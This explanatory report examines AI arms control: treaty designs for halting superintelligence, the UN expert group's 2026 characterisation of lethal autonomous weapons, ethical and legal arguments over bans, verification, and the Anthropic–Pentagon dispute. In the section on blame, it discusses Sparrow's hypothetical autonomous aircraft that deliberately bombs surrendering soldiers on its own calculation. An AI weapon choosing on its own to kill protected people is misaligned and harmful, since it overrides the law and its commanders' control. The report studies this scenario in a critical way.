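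Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues unless both leading powers want to lift it, whereas under Finke's plan it ends unless the members agree to continue it. A government that fears superintelligence would prefer the MIRI draft, and one that mainly fears falling behind would prefer Finke's plan. Finke's plan is probably easier to sign, but a sceptical government could join, refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five years to pass.

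Withdrawal raises the same problem. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and Finke argues that they are less likely to join an agreement they can't leave and more likely to break it if they do join. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond.

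Four months' notice of withdrawal would do little to protect the remaining members, because a departing country that kept its data centres could train a forbidden model within days of the notice running out. Scher and colleagues therefore require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines. It could still face military action after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence.

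Smaller countries might accept those terms in return for access to chips. The United States and China seem very unlikely to dismantle their own AI industries in order to leave a treaty, and neither could safely force the other to do so. Scher and colleagues mention the less violent option of making chips that run only while several countries keep approving their licences. If one country left, the others could stop approving its chips. Both powers would have to trust the hardware, and each would give its main rival a way to switch off its data centres.

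## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Negotiators on autonomous weapons must describe in words what they want to limit, whereas a treaty on AI training can use a number, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The latest description comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed the subject since 2017. The group calls its text a working characterisation, not a final legal definition. The text forbids nothing by itself, but it could determine which weapons later rules apply to.

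### The wording, clause by clause

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text many times. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is one full draft. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the new wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

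| Clause | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of these "operating together" |
| Tasks | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deadliness | Only the word "lethal" in the name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
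| Human role | No intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |

To count as an autonomous weapon, the system itself has to be able to identify, select and engage a target. It identifies a target by recognising that an object matches a description, such as a type of tank. It selects the target by choosing that tank as the one to attack, and engages it by using force. Flying or steering without help isn't enough. States have never agreed exactly where selection begins, as Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

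Before the group adopted the new phrase, In den Bosch put his understanding of it on record, even though "can" and "is capable of" look like synonyms. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had rejected proposals to include those two criteria. A gun built to shoot down missiles is therefore covered if it can also kill people.

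Some states wanted the text to mention lethal force. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb to an autonomous weapon and survive, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the compromise, a system must be capable of killing, but no one has to die for it to be covered. A drone with an explosive charge is covered even if an army uses it only to destroy empty trucks, while a drone that catches other drones in a net probably isn't. If coverage depended on a death, commanders wouldn't know whether the rules applied until after the attack.

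A weapon system's camera, computer and warhead can be in different places, so a definition needs to specify which parts count. Under the December draft, a component counted only if it was functionally integrated with the weapon. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which was not part of the weapon system because the battery can fire without the data. The later wording, "operating together", is looser and could cover any sensor in a network that helps to find a target. In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this. If Sari is right, states might have to give radars and data-analysis software the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

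Both supervised and unsupervised weapons count as autonomous, because a sailor who watches an automatic gun and could stop it, but does nothing, has not intervened.

### Why setting the parameters isn't enough

Suppose an officer orders a drone to attack any enemy tank in a certain valley during the next 30 minutes. The drone finds three tanks and selects one to attack. Under sub-paragraph A, the drone still falls within the characterisation even though the officer chose the category of target. People set the target parameters of every weapon, so excluding weapons on that basis would exclude all of them.

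A second sentence in the sub-paragraph excludes a system when the people responsible for the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified themselves. If the officer had seen four tanks on a screen and sent the drone against those four, the drone would be outside the characterisation.

The same drone can therefore be covered or not, depending on its orders. This is hard to reconcile with the chair's statement that only capability matters. Several states feared a loophole. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had chosen each one. Ireland pointed out that an officer's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. For example, a truck that carried soldiers at noon may carry refugees by evening. On 31 August, In den Bosch proposed that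 people should also have to determine the moment of engagement, to address weapons that lie dormant for long periods after someone has set their targets.

### Weapons that are easy to confuse

A **remotely piloted drone** may take off, navigate and land by itself, but it isn't an autonomous weapon if a pilot chooses the target and fires.

A **mine** attacks without human intervention, but it explodes when something presses on it or comes near, and doesn't choose between possible targets. Most states in the expert group think the characterisation doesn't cover mines, which another CCW protocol regulates.

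A homing missile fired at one known radar adjusts its aim but does not choose its target. Sari notes that this distinction is less clear if the crew lets the missile attack any radar of a certain type within a search area.

A **loitering munition** circles over an area before it dives onto a target and explodes. The term covers both models that send video to an operator who picks the target and models that pick the target themselves.

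**Decision-support software** recommends targets but uses no force. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier draft would not cover such software. Australia's delegate said in August 2026 that the aim was not to cover it. It is still somewhat unclear whether the words "operating together" cover software that feeds targets directly to an autonomous weapon.

### Three standards of human control

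A weapon can meet the characterisation and still be under some human control. Three rival phrases describe how much control a rule should require.

Campaigners have called for **meaningful human control** since 2013, and the International Committee of the Red Cross still used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026). The phrase has no agreed definition. Bangladesh's strict version requires a person to determine the specific targets, not just the category of target. A looser version allows a weapon to choose its own targets if its users understand the weapon and tightly limit what it can attack, where and for how long.

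The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two firm limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops for a day can be a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon detects it.

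**Context-appropriate human judgement and control** was the phrase in the December 2025 draft, which listed measures that states "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- stop the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
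- make sure that it can be switched off in time, or that it disables or destroys itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects"

These measures would let a machine choose individual targets within limits set by people. When Türkiye accepted the 2026 text, it called the requirement "control and human judgment", a reordering that makes it unclear whether "human" still applies to "control". It added that the requirement did not mean constant, direct human control in every phase of use. Russia wants each state to decide the forms of control for itself, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The requirement would rule out very little if every state did this.

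Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once an operator has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It dates from 2012, and Sari's August 2026 paper cites the January 2023 version.

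The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise the judgement before launch by deciding where and when to use the weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attack.

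### Five cases

The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has been in service since 1980, and more than 20 other countries have adopted it. In automatic mode, it searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires without input from the crew. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used one to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen. Phalanx can also hit crewed aircraft. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. Because the gun can kill people, the adopted text appears to cover it.

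Israel's Harpy is a loitering anti-radar munition. It flies to an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without further confirmation. People choose the category and the area, but Harpy finds the individual radar, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. The closely related Harop can also work with an operator who watches by video. Pakistan said in May 2025 that it had shot down Harops launched by India. That is good evidence that armies use such munitions, but it doesn't show whether operators or the munitions chose the targets.

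**Some drones complete an attack after losing their radio link.** Jamming has made this common in Ukraine. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A person has chosen the specific vehicle, so the exclusion applies unless the drone loses that vehicle and looks for another. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. A drone used that way would be covered, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy and is about what the V2U can do, not how often it has done it.

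In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing some of the people whom a program called Lavender marked as targets in Gaza, mostly to check that they were male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. In the magazine's account, a person still approved each target, so the characterisation would not cover this arrangement. But the officer may have known less about the target than a Phalanx crew knows about an incoming missile.

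A swarm told to attack any armed person in an area clearly counts as an autonomous weapon, because it would identify, select and kill people. The order only sets the criteria for a target, and a hunter, a police officer or a soldier trying to surrender might meet them.

There is little public evidence of such a weapon. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used swarming software more than 100 times, typically with three drones, but a person still authorised the strikes. The best-known candidate for a weapon that attacked people by itself is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, used in Libya in 2020. A UN panel described it as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, but didn't establish that it had chosen its own targets there or killed anyone while doing so.

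The three standards give quite different answers:

| Case | Covered by the 2026 text? | Strict meaningful human control | December 2025 draft's measures | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun | Yes | Not met in automatic mode | Met if the crew limits it and can switch it off | Allowed without senior review |
| Anti-radar munition | Yes | Not met | Could be met with limits on area and time | Allowed after senior review |
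| Drone that loses its link | No, if a person chose the specific target | Met if that choice still holds | Don't apply | Allowed as semi-autonomous |
| Hasty approval | No | Not met if the officer can't really check | Don't apply | Allowed, because a person selects |
| Swarm against armed people | Yes | Not met | Not met, since people aren't "military objects" | Possible after senior review, if lawful |

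Only the last of the December measures would have ruled out the swarm. By August 2026, the draft no longer limited use to objects that are military by nature, and it had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked for both the limit and the ban.

### What turns on the definition

A broad definition covers weapons that have been in service for decades. If a treaty banned every weapon that fits the adopted characterisation, navies would have to give up the automatic mode of guns that protect their crews from missiles. Czechia warned in August against automatically including air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. The characterisation allows states to exclude certain types later.

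The breadth of the definition matters much less if a treaty regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them. A Phalanx crew could already comply with most of the December measures, because the gun defends a small area against a narrow class of targets and the crew can turn it off. States that want a broad definition can make it easier to accept by limiting strict prohibitions to a smaller group, such as weapons that target people.

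A narrow definition can leave a treaty with almost nothing to regulate. In 2018 China suggested a definition limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn by themselves beyond human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A definition limited to systems that perform the whole targeting process, from finding possible targets to approving them, would also cover almost nothing. Sari thinks no weapon now deployed could realistically do all this, because it would need computing power and intelligence data close to those of a headquarters.

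The adopted text covers a broad range of machines but leaves a wide exception for human decisions. An army could avoid any rules based on it by having an officer approve a long list of proposed targets without properly checking any of them. To close that gap, a treaty would need to set a standard for the quality of the human decision as well as define the weapon.

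## The case for and against banning autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doesn't want to ban every weapon that fits the expert group's description. The aim, the ICRC (2026) wrote in an August advocacy paper, is to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable ones". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the plan in two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would restrict all the others by:

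- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, over what area and how often a weapon can strike
- allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- requiring a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time

The ICRC first presented its recommendations to states in May 2021. Its August 2026 working paper called the expert group's draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. The draft already prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it didn't ban targeting people. The ICRC therefore proposed a clause against developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the general description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings, such as a shape or a heat pattern. On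 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for this ban.

The ban on unpredictable weapons mostly concerns machine learning. If a weapon keeps learning after launch, or if hundreds of drones react to one another, a commander may not be able to predict the targets, which the ICRC compares to firing blind.

### The law of war

The legal argument for these rules has three premises:

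1. An attacker must judge whether each target is lawful in the circumstances of the moment.
2. A machine can't make that judgement.
3. The person who launches the machine can't make it in advance, because they don't know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

Surrender can be difficult to recognise. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal at all. The ICRC warns that a swarm that couldn't recognise such people might leave no survivors, and fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argued that a robot, unlike a soldier, can't understand the intentions that distinguish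 a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter.

The best-known reply came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that robots might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, because its commander can accept losing it. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it could have better sensors than a person. People under stress often fit new information to what they already believe, which may be why the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thinks armies might have a duty to use robots if doing so would kill fewer civilians. But his group had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily".

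In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepted part of this. He thought robots might identify submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area more reliably than people do, partly because few civilians would be nearby. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of military targets and mistakes 1% of civilians and civilian ships for military targets. In a stretch of sea with 20 warships and 10 merchant ships, it would attack 19 warships and probably no merchant ships. In a town with 20 fighters and 2,000 civilians, it would attack 19 fighters and about 20 civilians.

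Sparrow rejected Arkin's comparison of autonomous weapons with human soldiers as the wrong standard. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. This argument is right about blame but less convincing about the choice of weapons. Armies already use artillery knowing that some shells will miss, and IHL requires them, where feasible, to choose the weapon that will harm civilians least.

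The premise about machines has also become weaker. In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine that a computer without human-level general intelligence could tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush, and AI has advanced greatly since then. But there is still too little public evidence of autonomous weapons attacking people to compare their record with that of soldiers.

The premise about users is stronger. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must be sure that every strike it might make will be lawful. A commander can be sure of this for a gun that guards a ship for an hour, but not for a drone that spends a week searching a city for trucks to attack. Better AI doesn't fully solve the problem, because the more freely a weapon interprets its sensor data, the harder it is for the commander to predict what it will do.

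### Who would be to blame

In *Killer robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame and rejected all of them:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. They also can't control what a machine does after it has learned from experience.
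- **The commander** sent the weapon but didn't choose the target.
- **The machine** can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow's other premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies at least that much respect. If both premises are true, using such a weapon is unethical.

Critics mostly dispute the claim about the commander. When a shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the fire is still responsible. Arkin takes the same view of robots, because they have no moral agency. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that the ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This could mean punishing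 a general for something nobody foresaw, but a general who had to sign that promise would probably demand very thorough tests.

Sparrow had anticipated the comparison with artillery and found it odd to treat a "smart" weapon's choices like the scatter of a dumb one. But his argument works only if the machine has enough agency to relieve the commander of blame and too little to bear the blame itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow acknowledged in 2016 that his argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some planned weapons will probably have no agency.

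Courts usually convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or something close to it. An officer who had good reason to trust a drone may therefore have committed no crime if it kills the wrong people, and the fault may be spread among a contractor, a tester and a bad software update. The state would still be liable, but perhaps no individual would be. Armies can reduce this gap in accountability by naming a responsible commander for each weapon and recording what the weapon does.

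### Dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, even when a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it. He compared the decision to kill to a criminal trial, where an automatic process shouldn't decide a defendant's fate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made dignity part of his case for a moratorium in 2013. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

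One argument for a ban is that even an enemy is entitled to have a human decide whether to kill them, and that an autonomous weapon kills without anyone making that decision about that person.

One objection is that shells and mines don't deliberate either. Sparrow describes an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who will die there. A mine kills whoever steps on it. If a robot is only a tool, the person who launches it is the killer, and is hardly more distant from the victim than the missile officer.

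One reply is that the missile officer has at least decided to strike a particular place at a particular time. Nobody makes that decision when a mine explodes, but many people think anti-personnel mines are wrong too, and most states have banned them. The comparison may therefore be a stronger argument against mines than for autonomous weapons.

Sparrow's own case against autonomous weapons depends on social convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person. Societies differ on what counts as mutilation, but much less on the duty to respect the dead. Sparrow thinks using a robot to kill people expresses a similar contempt, and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. But respondents may have been worried about malfunctions, and conventions can change. Sparrow concedes that this makes the case weaker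 than many critics of the weapons would like.

Civilians might also prefer an accurate robot to frightened, heavily armed 19-year-olds. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives haven't freely consented to either. He is right that their preference wouldn't justify the attack, but it would be good evidence of which threat was worse. If robots did kill far fewer civilians, people would have to weigh the dignity of enemy fighters against the civilian lives saved, and could reasonably disagree about the answer.

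The dignity argument also applies to more weapons than the ICRC proposes to ban. An autonomous weapon that selects a tank kills the crew, and nobody has considered them individually. The ICRC's distinction between people and military objects makes more sense as a legal rule, because a person may stop being a lawful target much sooner than a tank does.

### Spread and escalation

Autonomous weapons might make wars more frequent and harder to stop. They could become cheap enough for many armies and armed groups to buy, and leaders might start wars more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. If the machines reacted faster than people could intervene, a small clash might escalate before anyone decided that it should. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the UN and the ICRC had jointly warned about the lower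 threshold for war. The two organizations renewed their appeal in August 2026 and said the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Most of these dangers are not specific to autonomy. Sparrow points out that remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, so a leader who wanted to fight a war without losing soldiers could still do so under a ban. Armed groups already modify commercial drones, and a treaty is unlikely to stop them.

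Speed is a more distinctive problem. Sparrow expects that once one country can use weapons without human oversight, its rivals will have a powerful reason to do the same, because a weapon that needs human approval may lose to one that doesn't. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game is weak evidence, but financial markets have had similar trouble. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% before they mostly recovered within the hour. A battle between two navies has no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to suspend trading.

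The ICRC also warns that police forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons if anyone develops them. Human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only as a last resort, a standard that would be hard for a machine to apply. This is a reason to ban the development of such weapons as well as their use in war.

### If the machine made no mistakes

If engineers built an autonomous weapon that never attacked anyone the law protects and never caused excessive civilian harm, some arguments for a ban would no longer apply, but others still would.

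| Argument | Against a perfectly accurate machine | What it supports now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Fails, because every strike would be lawful | A ban on unpredictable weapons, a halt on targeting people, and strict limits on the rest |
| Responsibility | Mostly fails, because there would be no war crimes and a commander could answer for lawful deaths | Restrictions, such as named commanders, records and explainable systems |
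| Dignity | Holds in full | A permanent ban on targeting people |
| Security | Holds, and may become stronger because more armies would want the weapon | Limits on speed, numbers and exports, or a ban if the main military powers join |

The legal argument is enough to justify a moratorium on using autonomous weapons to target people, but not a permanent ban, because it depends on what machines and their users can do. A permanent ban has to rest on arguments about dignity or security. In 2013, Arkin supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons could meet international standards, but he thought an outright ban was premature.

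### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and Arkin thought it seemed adequate for controlling autonomous ones. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review new weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants.

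Governments disagree about what the existing rules require. Only a minority are known to have a regular review process, and each judges its own weapons, usually in secret. A weapon that learns would also need a new review whenever the way it chooses targets changed. A treaty could settle some of these disagreements and establish what developers may build before they spend money on it. If the dignity argument is right, better reviews would not be enough, because reviewers check whether a weapon is lawful, and current law doesn't require a person to choose each target.

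### What a ban would give up

Automatic guns save the lives of ships' crews who would have no time to react to a missile. The ICRC's plan would mostly allow this use, because missiles and warplanes are military by nature. But it would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and attackers often fire missiles at cities. A strict reading of this rule could forbid air-defence guns from firing automatically where people need them most. States could make an exception for weapons that attack only missiles and drones, though falling debris would still be a danger.

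A ban on targeting people would be a greater military disadvantage on land. In a later article, Arkin proposed using autonomous weapons only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. All three would normally involve targeting people. Robots might save civilian lives on these missions, but this benefit is still hypothetical.

A ban based on the expert group's text would still let armies use drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, as long as a pilot chose the target.

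### Verification and cheating

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval to attack, because that depends on its software. An army could show inspectors software that waits for approval, then replace it on thousands of drones when a war began. A secret AI training run at least needs a large group of chips, which inspectors could look for.

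In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial way to verify compliance with a ban. Before each attack, the weapon system would record what its operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the recording secret but give a treaty organisation its hash, a short code calculated from the file. If another state alleged that a machine had chosen a target by itself, the army would have to produce the recording. Investigators would then recalculate the hash, which would differ from the original if anyone had altered the recording.

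This would expose later tampering, but not a recording that was false from the start or an attack that the army never recorded. It also works only after an attack, when people may already have died. Arkin's doubt that anyone could enforce a ban is therefore well founded for software. Some violations would still leave evidence, such as an advertisement for a drone that hunts people, wreckage containing the relevant software, or an engineer's testimony. Inspectors don't watch armies choose artillery targets, so much of IHL already depends on such evidence.

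If cheating is easy, the states that comply may be the ones that would have been careful anyway. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. This is a serious objection to a ban meant to prevent an arms race, because such a ban needs rivals to comply. It weakens the legal and dignity arguments less, because if using a weapon wrongs its victims, an enemy's use of it doesn't justify using it too. The ICRC's plan would also let a country that complied defend itself against a rival's drone swarm with autonomous anti-drone weapons in places without civilians.

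### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, limits would have to come from armed forces or their suppliers. In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, with which it had a contract, use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department rejected these conditions on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The US government then blacklisted Anthropic, according to *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death* by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Other AI companies accepted the department's demands, according to IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand*.

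The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is fairly strong evidence against relying on suppliers to restrict autonomous weapons. Anthropic's conditions applied only to its own models, and the Pentagon could buy from competitors. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that the company's position on weapons seemed to match the principle of human involvement in the UN talks. But Anthropic's objection was narrower than a moral objection to all such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and left open whether better ones might be.

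The case is weaker evidence about armed forces. A government can refuse to give a contractor a veto without planning to build the weapons in question, so Human Rights Watch went too far in calling the decision a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It is also reasonable to think that elected officials, not a company, should decide how an army fights. The Pentagon's own directive still requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

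The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Only the law would then limit their use, and no treaty yet forbids a drone from choosing people as targets.

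## The negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, most of the convention's members seemed ready to start formal negotiations, but after five days of talks they settled for two more years of work on a text that may never become binding.

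### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that a treaty on autonomous weapons would become the sixth protocol. His employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his detailed reports on the talks are partisan.

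A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which. Russia would therefore not have to join a protocol on autonomous weapons if the other members adopted one. But members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can formally object and stop the others from adopting rules for themselves within the convention.

Under this rule, a small chance of objection from each state can add up to a large chance that a text fails. If each of the 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Real states influence one another, and many stay silent about a text they dislike. Still, the easiest way to get a text adopted is to remove whatever anyone objects to.

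Consensus also applies to procedure, so a state can hold up a meeting by rejecting its agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Defenders of consensus reply that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. Those powers are also more likely to follow rules they have accepted.

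### From a call for a moratorium to the 2023 mandate

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on developing and using lethal autonomous robots. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject that November. They held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles created no new legal duties. At the 2021 Review Conference many states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but members could agree only on more talks.

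In November 2023 states gave the expert group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". A briefing by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called this a "carefully crafted formula". An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, so supporters of a treaty could see the work as a first draft, while opponents could see it as voluntary advice.

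The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the first draft in 2024.

### What the text lost

By December 2025, the draft text from the GGE on LAWS would bar armies from using autonomous weapons that were inherently indiscriminate, caused unnecessary suffering or for any other reason could not be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. It would also bar them from using weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and from directing any autonomous weapon against civilians. The draft called for human judgement and control.

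One clause went beyond use, stating that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. States could keep the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy these once they no longer needed them. The whole draft was provisional, because delegations had agreed that no part would be final until they had agreed on all of it.

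The group's official date for adopting its report is Friday, 4 September 2026, because delegates formally stopped the clock that evening. Human Rights Watch reported that the meeting ended early on Saturday. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can't comply with IHL | Prohibition on use | Restrictions remain |
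| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain", with a narrow exception | No clause |
| Design and development | Designers and developers must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Applicable law | International law, especially IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its abilities, limits and effects | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |

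Human Rights Watch also lists the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words is in the December draft, so they must have come from another version. On 3 September, In den Bosch had tried to save a paragraph by clarifying what its terms meant in this context. Some delegations didn't recognise those terms as agreed parts of IHL. They probably included some of the words Human Rights Watch lists.

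The cuts matter most before and after an attack. An engineer decides years before a war whether a drone will record why it chose a target. If it doesn't, investigators may be unable to find out why it hit a family's house, even though people are still responsible for the drone's use under the report.

### "Shall", "should" and "must"

In den Bosch deleted the manufacture clause the day before the group finished. According to the United Nations transcript, he said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language. His mandate left the nature of the instrument open, and a text full of "shall" would already have looked like a treaty.

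In den Bosch thought the usual softer word, "should", risked "watering down existing obligations". For example, the Arms Trade Treaty already forbids its parties to transfer weapons they know will be used to attack civilians. If the same states agreed that they "should" not transfer unlawful autonomous weapons, a government's lawyers could cite the new wording as evidence that restraint was optional. He removed the clause and noted that it might return in future negotiations.

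Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted the text. Armenia had wanted the group to address the risk that buyers would pass such weapons on to others. Without the clause, the report doesn't tell states to refrain from building or exporting a weapon they could never lawfully use.

Elsewhere the group compromised on the word "must". In a statement for the record on 4 September, Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used it, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye said it understood "must" to reflect only existing duties, and to apply to each state only as far as that state already had them. For example, Additional Protocol I requires legal reviews of new weapons, but Türkiye has not joined it. On Türkiye's reading, a sentence saying that states "must" conduct these reviews can restate a duty Germany already has without creating one for Türkiye.

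The United States had a related concern. On 3 September its delegate praised the text's overall balance but wanted every sentence presented as law to be legally accurate, since states are party to different treaties. The request seems reasonable, but it also gives a state that has joined few treaties an argument against almost any firm wording.

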